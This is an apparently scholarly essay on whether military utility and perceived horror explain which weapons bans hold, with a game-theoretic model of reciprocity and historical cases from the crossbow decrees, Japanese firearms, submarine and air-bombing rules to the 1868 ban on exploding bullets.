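# Military utility and perceived horror as predictors of successful weapons bans

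## The claim that utility and horror decide which weapons bans hold

States have tried for centuries to outlaw particular weapons, by treaty or by custom, with very uneven results. In the twelfth century, a Catholic Church council forbade the crossbow, but armies kept using it. Delegates to the 1899 Hague peace conference renounced gas shells and the dropping of explosives from balloons. Within two decades, aircraft were bombing cities and armies were regularly using gas on the Western Front. Most states have since given up chemical weapons, however, and a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people has so far held.

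According to a common explanation, a weapons ban holds when the weapon seems abhorrent and offers little decisive advantage. Military utility is the advantage a weapon gives its user over the alternatives, as states perceive it at the time. Perceived horror is how abhorrent people think a weapon is, because of the injury it causes, the civilians it kills or the order it upsets.

The claim about utility dates back to 1928, when M. W. Royse, a scholar of aerial bombardment, pointed out that the Hague delegates had kept the high-explosive shell, the mine and the torpedo. They had condemned expanding bullets, which Royse thought inefficient, and free balloons, which Royse thought useless. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015) quotes the realist position that a weapon's likelihood of being restricted runs "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Alfred Mahan, an American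 naval officer and delegate at The Hague, doubted the claim about horror, remarking that people had always called new weapons barbarous and had adopted them anyway.

### Three accounts of why bans succeed

Mahan's remark is the epigraph to the first of three modern attempts to explain the record. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, surveyed cases from poison to nuclear weapons and asked which properties of a weapon make states willing to accept rules about it. He settled on six:

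- Effectiveness, which he splits into access (reaching enemies who were out of reach before, as flame weapons do with men in bunkers) and dominance (winning battles or wars outright). Effective weapons resist regulation.
- Novelty, where the record points both ways. States accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from the air, and resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.
- Deployment. States give up weapons they have not yet fielded more readily than weapons their forces already rely on.
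- Medical compatibility. Weapons whose wounds a field hospital can treat resist regulation. Weapons whose wounds defeat standard treatment, such as fragments that X-rays cannot detect, tend to attract bans.
- Disruptiveness, meaning the power to upset a military or social hierarchy. Disruptive weapons resist regulation.
- Notoriety, whether it comes from instinctive disgust or from a well-run campaign. Notorious weapons are easier to regulate.

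Watts acknowledges that the list has limits. Politics, religion, timing and even personalities can outweigh the weapon's own traits, and limits on how armies use a weapon can succeed even when a ban on it does not.

Crootof, also a legal scholar, studied only bans and found eight traits that successful ones share. It helps if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, is ineffective, or does a job that states can do by other means. It also helps to have a clear and narrow prohibition, earlier rules on similar weapons, public concern backed by organised campaigning, and commitment from enough of the states that matter. Some of these traits are weak predictors. Advocates of nearly every modern ban, failed or successful, have argued that the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, so the argument does little to separate the successes from the failures. Most of the failed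 bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and that, at the time, did something no other weapon could. A few months later, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) merged her list with Watts's into twelve conditions. One addition, which is important below, is that outsiders must be able to identify violations.

The third account condenses these lists into the model closest to the popular two-variable claim, but utility and horror are only half of its explanation. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, separate the desirability of arms control from its feasibility. Desirability is a balance between a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness". Feasibility depends on whether states are clear about what they are renouncing, whether their forces can comply, whether each state can verify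 what the others are doing, and how many states must take part. Arms control is most likely to succeed when both desirability and feasibility are high.

Scharre and Lamberth overstate the earlier work when they report that Watts and Crootof agree in treating effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Watts writes that effectiveness "may be" the most important. Crootof states in a footnote that she does not discuss the relative weight of her factors, and she calls state commitment the best indicator of success. Commitment is hard to use as a predictor, though, because a state committed to a ban has already decided that it can do without the weapon, and Crootof herself treats the other seven traits as contributing to that decision. The firm ranking is Scharre and Lamberth's own. They call military value the most important influence on desirability, but add that it would be too simple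 to conclude that states never ban a useful weapon.

### What counts as utility and what counts as horror

A weapon's military utility depends on how much it adds to the alternatives. A laser that permanently blinds infantry would be effective, but it adds little because a laser that dazzles them for a few minutes has much the same military effect. Crootof lists effectiveness and the existence of substitutes as separate traits, but measuring utility against the alternatives combines them.

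Utility also has to be judged by what states believed at the time, or the claim becomes circular. Once a ban has held for decades, commentators tend to say the weapon never mattered much. Watts, for example, writes that chemical weapons never seemed to offer enough advantage to count as effective. Crootof says that they have proved useful in many situations, and Scharre and Lamberth agree, since the threat of gas alone forces an enemy to fight in masks that restrict sight, breathing and aim. The gas ban therefore supports the claim only if the historian coding it considers gas useless, and is otherwise an exception.

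Perceived horror has three sources, which do not always occur together. A weapon may injure soldiers cruelly, or it may kill civilians, who should not have been targets. It may also disrupt the social order and threaten those who stand to lose from the change, as the crossbow did by letting a commoner kill a mounted nobleman.

The law of war, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict, contains a test for each of the first two. The test for cruel injury is whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, meaning more injury than is needed to put combatants out of action. States first wrote this test into a treaty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 and have disagreed about its meaning ever since. Watts attributes part of the disagreement to translation. Some English texts forbid weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which refers to the designer's intention,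 while others forbid weapons "of a nature to cause" it, which refers to the weapon's effects.

In 1997 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to replace the argument with medical thresholds. Under its proposal a weapon would fail if it foreseeably met any one of four conditions:

- it caused a specific disease, abnormal state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- it killed more than 25 percent of those it wounded in the field, or more than 5 percent of those who reached hospital;
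- it produced wounds of the gravest class on the Red Cross scale;
- it had effects for which no proven treatment existed.

States objected that the data came from Red Cross hospitals, where most patients were civilians who had not received the first aid that armies provide. The ICRC had dropped the project by 2001.

The test for civilian death is whether a weapon is indiscriminate. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a weapon is indiscriminate if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the protocol requires. Long-range rockets without guidance are the usual example of the first problem, and biological agents, which reproduce and spread, are the usual example of the second. This test is easier to state than the test of unnecessary suffering, but states still apply it differently. Campaigners call anti-personnel mines indiscriminate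 by nature, and the United States has replied that mines which switch themselves off are not. Weapons that fail the test are not always banned. Crootof notes that nuclear weapons had not been, despite near-universal agreement that they are indiscriminate.

No legal test exists for social disruption, and the three accounts disagree about how it affects the case for a ban. Scharre and Lamberth hold that it adds to a weapon's horror and so makes a ban more desirable. Watts treats it as an especially strong sign that regulation will fail. These positions are compatible, since the first concerns whether people want a ban and the second whether it succeeds. Rulers try to suppress weapons that threaten them, but a weapon usually threatens them because it works, which gives others a strong reason to adopt it. Disruptive weapons therefore tend to be both more horrifying and more useful. Poison is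 the exception. Assassins used it to upset political orders, but it never transformed open battle, and Watts suggests that this may be why states tolerated a ban on it.

Perceived horror also depends partly on history. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him, or why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war. They trace such judgments to old prohibitions that later ones built on. A ban can also create the revulsion that seems to explain it. Many observers credit the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines with much of the stigma those mines now carry. Anyone testing the claim therefore has to consider how abhorrent a weapon seemed before states banned it, not only how it seems now.

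### Kinds of ban, and when one holds

The word "ban" covers rules of different strength. A use ban forbids using a weapon in war but lets states own it. A possession ban also forbids developing, making or stockpiling it; the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the fullest example. A restriction on use forbids a weapon only against some targets or in some circumstances. For example, the use of incendiary weapons is limited where civilians are concentrated but lawful against soldiers elsewhere. Some bans are also pre-emptive, meaning that states agree to them before the weapon is in general military service.

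Several of these rules belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans nothing itself but lets its members add a separate protocol for each weapon. They have so far adopted five, on undetectable fragments, mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and the explosive remnants of war.

Members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. When they met in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and early on the last day the delegates replaced it with "elaborate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)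 reported that the 128 parties ended with a two-year mandate to draft an instrument and will settle its legal force later.

The CCW adopts a protocol only if no member values the weapon enough to object, so its record cannot show whether bans on the weapons with the highest utility would hold. States that want a stronger rule can negotiate outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions (containers that scatter many small bombs). The resulting treaties ban possession, but the United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily in those weapons, have not joined them.

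Signatures are a poor measure of a ban's success. Crootof counts a ban as successful if states enact it and limit their use of the weapon, and doubts that a treaty counts as a successful ban if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Scharre and Lamberth judge success only by whether states' behaviour is restrained, with or without a treaty, and treat it as a matter of degree because even the best agreements have violators. Taken together, these criteria mean that a ban holds if it visibly restrains the states able to use the weapon, including in war, even if there are some violations. A ban on use can hold even while states keep full arsenals of the weapon, and decades of peace provide little evidence of whether it does.

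### What the claim predicts

Crossing the two variables gives four kinds of weapon, with a different prediction for each.

| | Low perceived horror | High perceived horror |
|---|---|---|
| **Low military utility** | Few states ask for a ban. If one exists, keeping it costs nothing. | States agree to a ban, and it holds in war. |
| **High military utility** | States agree to no ban, or abandon it once war shows what the weapon can do. | Horror creates demand for a ban and utility defeats it. At most, states accept restrictions on use. |

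The upper right cell is central to the claim, and undetectable fragments are the clearest example because they make surgery harder but don't help win battles. Counting successes in the upper left cell can mislead, because a ban on a weapon nobody wants will hold whether or not the weapon horrifies anyone.

The lower right cell, for weapons that are both abhorrent and very useful, is the hardest test of the claim. "Abhorrent and of little use" doesn't predict whether a ban on such a weapon will hold unless one variable outweighs the other. Scharre and Lamberth argue that utility outweighs horror by comparing nuclear with chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering and kill more civilians, so if horror decided the matter, states would have given them up first. States gave up gas instead, which Scharre and Lamberth explain by saying that nuclear weapons offer a decisive advantage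 and gas does not. A full ban that held on a decisive weapon would be strong evidence against the claim, as would the collapse of a ban on a weapon that was both useless and loathed.

Watts is right that states will often agree to restrict the use of a weapon they refuse to ban, but keeping to the restrictions is harder. Scharre and Lamberth find that rules allowing submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others broke down in wartime, while complete bans mostly did better.

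### Why restraint can last between enemies

None of this explains why a state at war would leave a useful weapon unused when no court can stop it. The usual answer is reciprocity: each side holds back because it expects the other to answer a violation in kind. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Lamberth and Scharre present a later version of their model, cites a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that reciprocity was key to compliance with the laws of war, that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare".

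A simple repeated game shows how utility and horror affect this calculation. In each round, two enemies choose whether to use a weapon. A side that uses it alone gets T. If both hold back, each gets R, and if both use it, each gets P, where T > R > P. Each side holds back until the other uses the weapon, after which both use it in every round. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a side puts on the next round relative to the present one. This weight is low for a government that is impatient or expects to lose the war soon.

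Holding back for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). Breaking the rule brings T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + dP/(1−d). Restraint is the better choice when the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives the condition

d ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The payoffs below are illustrative and come from no source. R is set at 0 throughout.

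| Weapon | T | P | Lowest weight on the future at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small advantage, dreaded in enemy hands | 2 | −6 | 0.25 |
| Large advantage, equally dreaded | 10 | −6 | 0.63 |
| Large advantage, little dreaded | 10 | −2 | 0.83 |

Even a short-sighted government keeps the rule for the first weapon, but only a government that cares about the future almost as much as the present keeps it for the third.

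Horror lowers the threshold in two ways. Revulsion among soldiers, voters or allies at their own side's use of the weapon lowers T, and fear of suffering the weapon lowers P. Either can occur without the other. For example, a government may feel no disgust at gassing enemy troops but still dread gas attacks on its own cities.

The second channel complicates the claim, because a very powerful weapon is also terrible to be attacked with. If T stays at 10 and P is set at −100, as one might for nuclear weapons, the threshold falls to 0.09, and mutual restraint in use is easy to sustain even though utility is very high. This result does not extend to a possession ban, because P stays that low only while the other side still has the weapon. High utility can therefore defeat a possession ban without ending restraint in use.

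The same game can represent Scharre and Lamberth's feasibility factors. If a violation stays hidden for one extra round, the violator collects T twice before retaliation begins, and the threshold rises to its square root, from 0.25 to 0.5 or from 0.63 to 0.79. Verification helps keep the threshold lower by exposing violations sooner. Unclear rules and accidental violations can set off retaliation that neither side wanted. Each additional state adds a government that must value the future enough to meet the threshold.

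The game also depends on the victim being able to retaliate in kind. When the victim cannot, the violator keeps receiving T and has no reason to stop. Scharre and Lamberth cite Bashar al-Assad's use of gas against Syrians, and Germany's use of it in the Second World War only against people who could not retaliate. A weapons taboo, a prohibition so ingrained that leaders rule the weapon out before weighing its advantages and drawbacks, would restrain a state even in those cases. The best evidence of whether a taboo or reciprocity restrains a state is therefore how it treats enemies who cannot retaliate.

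## Crossbows, submarines and bombing from the air

A medieval pope condemned the crossbow, and governments between the world wars condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. All three weapons were both useful and abhorrent, and the claim predicts that such weapons will face at most restrictions on their use. Submarines and bombers roughly fit that prediction, but the restrictions then failed too. They may have failed only because the weapons were useful, or because rules that permit some uses of a weapon and forbid others are inherently fragile.

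### The crossbow decrees

Pope Urban II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians at a synod in Rome in 1097. The Second Lateran Council renewed the ban in 1139. According to Marek (2023), in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, the council also extended it to ordinary bows. The council's canon 29 imposed anathema, a solemn form of excommunication, on anyone who practised this "deadly and God-detested art" on Christians (translation from Medieval Sourcebook's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*).

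Neither decree gives a reason, so historians have to guess. The Fitzwilliam Museum's *The crossbow in battle* points to the terrible wounds that crossbow bolts caused. Scharre and Lamberth reject another theory, that killing from a distance seemed inhuman, because ordinary bows killed from further away and had long been used without objection. They prefer the political explanation, that the crossbow let commoners kill knights. By the eleventh century a bolt could reliably pierce the best armour, and shooting a crossbow took little training. Artists of the time often painted demons holding crossbows.

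The political theory is plausible but doesn't fit the canon of 1139 very well, because the canon also condemns archers, who had been shooting at knights for a long time. The mention of archers also weakens the argument that nobody objected to ordinary bows.

The papal decrees did not keep the crossbow out of Christian armies. A chronicler quoted by Marek recalled that it was very rare in France until Richard I of England began to spread it there in about 1185. Richard also used it to great effect against Muslims, whom the decrees did not protect, and a crossbow bolt killed him in 1199. By then the weapon was in widespread use. *English government bought many millions of crossbow bolts during thirteenth century* (2013), which reports research by the historian David Bachrach, describes at least six royal workshops under King John and orders for just under 200,000 bolts in 1211 alone. Watts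 adds that some cities made owning a crossbow a condition of citizenship.

This is an example of utility prevailing over horror only if the canon was a weapons ban. In a footnote, Watts reports a doubt about that from H. J. Schroeder, a priest who translated the canons in 1937, and says he lacks the background to settle it. Schroeder thought the text seemed to refer to a kind of tournament in which men shot arrows and other projectiles for a wager, a practice that Urban II had already condemned in 1097. His translation has "slingers" where others have "crossbowmen".

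Medieval lawyers, however, discussed the canon as a rule about war. Raymond of Peñafort included it in the Decretals of 1234, an official collection of church law, and the commentators whom Marek surveys held that it did not apply in a just war. On this reading, the Church wanted to reduce fighting among Christians in general and had no particular interest in the crossbow. Other canons of the same council support Marek, including one that imposed the Truce of God, which forbade fighting from Wednesday evening to Monday morning. The papacy also did not treat the weapon as forbidden to itself. In 1239 the pope accepted a French count's offer of the service of 40 knights and 10 mounted crossbowmen.

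If the lawyers were right about the exception, the canon restricted rulers very little, since few of them thought their own wars unjust. The crossbow's spread still shows that disapproval does not stop armies from adopting an effective weapon, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when states seriously try to give one up.

English kings later restricted the crossbow so that commoners would keep practising with the longbow, not because of the crossbow's horror. A series of acts of Parliament between 1508 and 1542 limited crossbow ownership. England's armies relied on the longbow, which could shoot five or six arrows for every crossbow bolt, and having this better alternative made the crossbow easier to give up.

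### Japan's retreat from firearms

A weapon's utility also depends on whether there is an enemy to use it against, as the history of guns in Japan shows. Firearms arrived there in the mid-1500s, and tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them when Japan invaded Korea in 1592. In 1603 Tokugawa Ieyasu ended a long period of civil war and founded the Tokugawa shogunate, which governed for more than 250 years. The shogunate ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, required official approval for every gun order, and approved almost none but its own. From 1609 it paid the gunsmiths a salary whether they made guns or not, and some of them began making swords.

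Japan's government never outlawed guns. It bought 250 to 300 small ones every second year and a few dozen large ones in the years between. At that rate, a century's production of small guns would have armed about 3 percent of the country's half a million samurai, the hereditary warrior class.

Jensen (2015), in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict), writes that Japan's attempt to ban firearms failed after a short time because no nation could resist their benefits while its competitors had them. He cites Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun*, but Scharre and Lamberth base their account of a 250-year retreat from firearms on the same book. The longer chronology is more convincing because it agrees with what the American commodore Matthew Perry found when he sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853. Japan's coastal cannon were more than 200 years old and fired six-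 to eight-pound shot, while Perry's guns fired 64-pound shot.

Samurai culture helps explain Japan's retreat from guns. The samurai revered the sword, and they made up 7 to 10 percent of the population, compared with less than 1 percent for the warrior classes of Europe. But the samurai had used guns in large numbers while they were fighting one another, and that fighting stopped after 1603. Japan was an island country with weak neighbours, and apart from a brief rebellion by a Christian minority in 1637, the shogunate faced no serious opposition at home. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that for 250 years Japan had no battles in which guns would have been useful.

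England had no such security. In 1523 Henry VIII forbade anyone earning less than £100 a year to own a gun, which in effect reserved guns for the rich. Twenty years later he went to war with France and allowed every male aged 16 or over to have one.

The gun was as effective in Japan as in England, but it had much less military utility in Japan because the country had no one to fight. That supports the claim, but it also limits what we can conclude from the Japanese case. A single government controlled the supply of guns and did not have to trust an enemy to show the same restraint, and no war tested the arrangement. The arrangement did not last long once Perry's ships had revealed a threat. The shogunate fell in 1867, and its successor quickly built a modern army and navy.

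### Submarines and merchant ships

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the Hague conference of 1899. Few delegates expected much of them, since their short range seemed to limit them to defending coasts, but a coastal defence weapon was attractive to smaller countries that could not afford large navies. The proposal failed, so submarines came under the rules that already governed surface warships.

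Those rules, known as prize law, allowed a warship to attack an enemy warship without warning but treated merchant sailors as noncombatants. A warship had to stop a merchant ship and search it before seizing its cargo, and could sink it only in certain circumstances and after getting the crew to safety. A cruiser could do all this at little risk, but a submarine's main protection was staying out of sight. On the surface, a merchant ship could sink it by ramming it or with a few guns. A submarine also had no room for rescued sailors and could not spare men to sail a captured ship into port.

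German submarines nevertheless obeyed prize law in the first months of the First World War. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area and in effect blockaded Germany. Germany responded in February 1915 by announcing it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. In May one of its submarines torpedoed the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests, Germany ordered its commanders to spare passenger ships. It then alternated between attack and restraint until January 1917, when it declared unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of breaking the stalemate. The United States entered the war in April.

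Britain contributed to the collapse. It had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913 and assured other governments that the guns were purely defensive, while telling captains to fire on any submarine obviously pursuing them and to ram any that surfaced. A German commander who gave a warning therefore risked attack. Reciprocity did little to restrain Germany because Britain's surface fleet was already cutting off German trade, which left Britain with no equivalent punishment to threaten.

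Revulsion at submarine warfare was widespread after the war. The American delegation to the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 received 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraints on submarines and 4,000 against, according to a count Watts takes from the military lawyer W. Hays Parks. Britain's Lord Balfour proposed a complete ban, predicting that states would use any submarines they were allowed for "the illegitimate destruction of commerce". Britain also had an interest in a ban because it had a large surface fleet to protect. France and others replied that the problem was how navies used the weapon, not the weapon itself. Britain tried again in London in 1930, this time with American support, but Japan and other states refused.

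The conference instead agreed to restrict how submarines could be used. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied the rules for surface ships to submarines, and a 1936 protocol restated it for other countries to join, which about forty eventually did. The article, as Jensen quotes it, barred warships and submarines from sinking a merchant vessel without first putting its passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety", unless the vessel persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a safe place only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near.

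States had thus agreed to the procedure that had proved unworkable fifteen years earlier. Parks thought the rules' sponsors had done this deliberately, to make the submarine obsolete through humanitarian law after failing to abolish it through arms control. Under the rules, a submarine could still attack warships but would be nearly useless against the merchant shipping that an island such as Britain depended on.

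The protocol lasted a few weeks in the Second World War. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ones could now radio a submarine's position to British warships. Germany soon allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped or that sailed without lights near Britain, and later abandoned the remaining limits. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found the German naval chief Karl Dönitz guilty of violating the protocol but imposed no punishment for it.

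### Rules for bombing from the air

States began to restrict aerial bombing before their aircraft could do much of it. According to Jensen, the delegates of 1899 rejected a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons and chose a five-year pause so that they could see how the technology developed. Further rules and appeals followed over the next forty years.

| Year | Rule | What became of it |
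|---|---|---|
| 1899 | No projectiles or explosives from balloons or similar new craft for five years | Expired |
| 1907 | The same prohibition, until the end of a third Hague conference | Germany, France and Russia did not sign, and the third conference never met |
| 1907 | No attack "by whatever means" on undefended towns | Became law, but left open what counted as undefended |
| 1923 | No bombing to terrorise civilians; military targets only | States never adopted it |
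| 1938 | League of Nations resolution against intentional or negligent bombing of civilians | Passed unanimously |
| 1939 | President Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians and unfortified cities | Britain, France and Germany agreed to it |

A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, missed its target and killed nine civilians. Soon all sides were bombing each other's cities. Germany's 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people, while some 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles died in the war. The bombs were too inaccurate to do much military damage, but they frightened Londoners, who called the airships "baby-killers".

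That fear influenced military planners. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet argued that bombing cities would break down social order and force a government to make peace. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, apparently without any evidence. Many people also believed that no defence could stop a bomber force, in which case the safest plan was to strike first and hard. Britain invested heavily in long-range bombers because of these ideas.

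Bombing was therefore expected to be much more useful than it had yet proved, and that expectation was enough to prevent a ban on bombers. In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing all bombers, but other governments rejected the plan, partly because an air force could convert civilian aircraft into bombers.

The unadopted rules of 1923 also show how hard it was to write a restriction. Factories, ports and railway stations were usually in or near cities. The draft prohibited aircraft from attacking such a target if they could not hit it without indiscriminately bombing civilians. Near the front, however, it allowed them to bomb towns if the concentration of troops was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Two enemies could easily disagree about whether a particular raid met that standard.

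### From Warsaw to the Blitz

Germany accepted Roosevelt's appeal in September 1939 and, almost at once, carried out a massive bombing campaign in Poland. It argued that the 1907 rule protected only undefended towns and that Warsaw had defences. Poland could do little in return, and managed only a single air attack on a German factory. Hitler was much more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and forbade air attacks even on British naval forces unless Britain attacked first. This suggests that fear of reprisal, rather than any moral objection to bombing civilians, restrained Germany.

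Restraint between Germany and Britain then gave way in stages:

- Britain bombed German ships from the beginning but left targets on land alone because of the risk to civilians.
- In May 1940 Germany bombed Rotterdam. The raid killed about 1,000 people, although Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain responded by attacking oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities, with bombers so inaccurate that they were in practice bombing the cities themselves.
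- Germany began small raids on Britain, under orders to hit military and industrial targets and to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths. Hitler reserved for himself the decision to launch "terror attacks" as a reprisal.
- On 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler publicly promised to eradicate British cities. The Blitz, Germany's campaign against London, followed.

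After that, each government tried to break the other's will by bombing its civilians. The Royal Air Force estimated that more than 20 German cities were at least 40 percent destroyed, and bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians over the whole war. Contrary to Douhet's prediction, morale did not collapse in either country.

Jensen nonetheless counts the submarine and the aeroplane as cases in which early calls for a ban proved unfounded, because the general law of war could adapt to both. Governments did write more specific rules on air attack after 1945. But it is hard to see the general law as a success during the Second World War, when neither side complied with the submarine protocol and both deliberately bombed civilians.

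### Useful weapons and partial rules

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure to protect cities to the form of the rule rather than to the utility of bombing them. City bombing was largely ineffective and almost everyone condemned it, and they find no evidence that British or German leaders expected it to bring a quick surrender. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies who cannot negotiate can still coordinate on a "focal point", a limit so simple and conspicuous that each expects the other to recognise it. "No gas" was such a limit, and it held between the same enemies in the same war. A rule that allowed bombing factories but not the houses beside them did not work as a focal point, because an inaccurate or lost crew could break it without orders and the victim could not tell whether the attack was deliberate.

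This explains the events of August 1940 well, but it is less convincing for May 1940, when Britain began to bomb targets on land. Until then, British aircraft had been allowed to attack ships but nothing ashore. Britain deliberately abandoned this clear limit before the blurred one gave way. The exaggerated reports from Rotterdam plainly influenced the decision, but so did the prospect of damaging Germany's oil supply, railways and industry. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro offers a different explanation, based on the culture of each country's armed forces.

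Submarines fit the utility explanation better. The rule was ambiguous in places, especially once merchant ships carried guns and sent radio reports, but a commander generally knew whether he had given a warning. Germany's leaders had kept to partial limits for much of the previous two years to avoid provoking the United States. In January 1917 they chose to abandon them because they thought unrestricted attacks might break the deadlock. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states could have agreed to a simpler rule, that submarines be used only against warships. Germany would then have had to give up the attacks on British trade that made the submarine so valuable.

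The two explanations also overlap, because the weapons' utility is a large part of why the rules were partial. Governments could have banned submarines outright in 1899, 1922 and 1930, and bombers in 1932, but each time enough of them wanted to keep the weapon to prevent a ban. They accepted limits that still let them use submarines to sink warships and bombers to hit factories. When war came, their forces were already using these weapons at sea and in the air, and could break the rules just by changing targets. Gas was also different in this respect, because commanders could keep it in central stores and no one could start using it without a decision from the top.

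## Exploding and expanding bullets

Since the late nineteenth century, armies have mostly refrained from shooting soldiers with bullets that explode or flatten in the body. Both kinds cause terrible wounds and, against a single soldier, do little that an ordinary bullet cannot, which makes them the usual example of high horror and low utility. Armies could easily make both, and Britain resisted the ban on expanding bullets, so states that accepted the bans gave up weapons they could have used.

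### Why Russia proposed banning its own invention

In 1863 Russian military engineers developed a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface, so that a rifleman could blow up an ammunition wagon from a distance. Several other armies soon had similar bullets. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) describes one by a British officer, Major Fosbery, that helped troops find the range in steep mountains, where distances are hard to judge. Fosbery added that it had a "strong moral effect" on the enemy. In 1867 the Russians altered their bullet so that it would also explode on hitting something soft, such as a man or a horse.

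Russian regulations had allowed each soldier only ten exploding bullets, but the government feared that in the heat of battle men would use them on other men. In 1868 Tsar Alexander II called for an international ban.

Historians disagree about his motives. The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven wrote in 1973 that he saw no self-interest behind the proposal. Twelve years later, as Watts points out, Kalshoven had changed his mind and attributed the proposal to Russia's worry about its own troops' vulnerability. The Russians said during the negotiations that they feared an expensive arms race. The bullet worked in ordinary rifles, so any army could adopt it cheaply. Russia would therefore have gained little from a short-lived lead, and it stood to lose a good deal once other armies had the bullet too.

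### The reasoning of the 1868 declaration

Sixteen states sent delegates to St Petersburg. Prussia wanted to discuss other weapons too. Britain, which had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on technology to make up for it, would discuss only the exploding bullet. In the end the delegates banned a single kind of projectile and put a general principle in the preamble, which is available in full as the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. They reasoned as follows:

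1. The only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces.
2. For that, it is enough to disable as many men as possible.
3. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that aim.
4. Using such weapons is therefore contrary to the laws of humanity.

An ordinary bullet already puts the man it hits out of action. If it also explodes, he suffers more and is more likely to die, but the army that shot him gains almost nothing, because such a small blast rarely disables anyone else. An artillery shell can disable a whole group, so the same objection does not apply to it. The delegates set the line between the two at 400 grams, which Scharre and Lamberth equate with roughly a 30 mm shell. They banned any projectile below that weight that was explosive or carried "fulminating or inflammable substances".

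The word "uselessly" complicates the claim about utility and horror because it makes utility part of the legal definition of horror. Suffering violates this principle only if it brings no military benefit. Armies can nearly always do without a weapon that plainly fails this test, so bans on such weapons unsurprisingly tend to hold.

Russia had asked for a partial ban that would let it keep using exploding bullets against ammunition wagons. It proposed either banning only bullets that exploded on soft targets or issuing exploding bullets only to selected troops. Neither idea looked workable in battle, and the delegates chose the simpler rule of a complete ban.

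The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if an outside state joined either side. A European army could therefore still fire exploding bullets at people in Asia or Africa. Governments that cared only about useless suffering would have had no reason for this limit. The limit makes more sense if each state was giving up the bullet in exchange for not facing it.

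### What remains of the 400-gram rule

Armies now routinely use projectiles that break the letter of the declaration:

- tracer bullets, which burn in flight so that the gunner can see where they are going;
- explosive rounds of about 12.7 to 20 mm, for use against aircraft and lightly armoured vehicles;
- 40 mm grenades, which infantry have fired from launchers since the Vietnam War.

Few governments have protested the erosion of the ban on explosive bullets. It began with aircraft, and the 1923 draft rules on air warfare would have allowed explosive bullets "by or against aircraft". Light armour then created a demand for rounds that could pierce a vehicle and explode inside it. Gary Solis, a scholar of the law of war whom Trobec quotes, considers that the declaration's operative part has "no longer any practical importance".

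Scharre and Lamberth are more positive. They think states have kept to the spirit of the ban, because armies do not intend any of these rounds to explode inside a person and have not commonly used bullets that do. Britain's military manual similarly rules out explosive rounds designed solely for use against people but permits those for destroying equipment, even if they happen to wound someone.

Lawyers still dispute how much of the old rule binds everyone. The ICRC holds that customary law forbids shooting people with bullets that explode in the body. The United States rejects that conclusion and, as Watts reads its position, accepts only a ban on projectiles designed specifically to explode there. Tom Ruys argues that only a ban on "single-enemy" explosive bullets survives. His version has the advantage of explaining why nobody objects when armies use small grenades against people, since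 one grenade can disable several at once.

This history is unusually good evidence that utility matters, because one treaty covered uses of very different military value. States stopped following the rule once explosive rounds became valuable against aircraft and vehicles, and small grenades against groups of men. They have continued to refrain from using explosive bullets against individual soldiers, where the explosive still added little.

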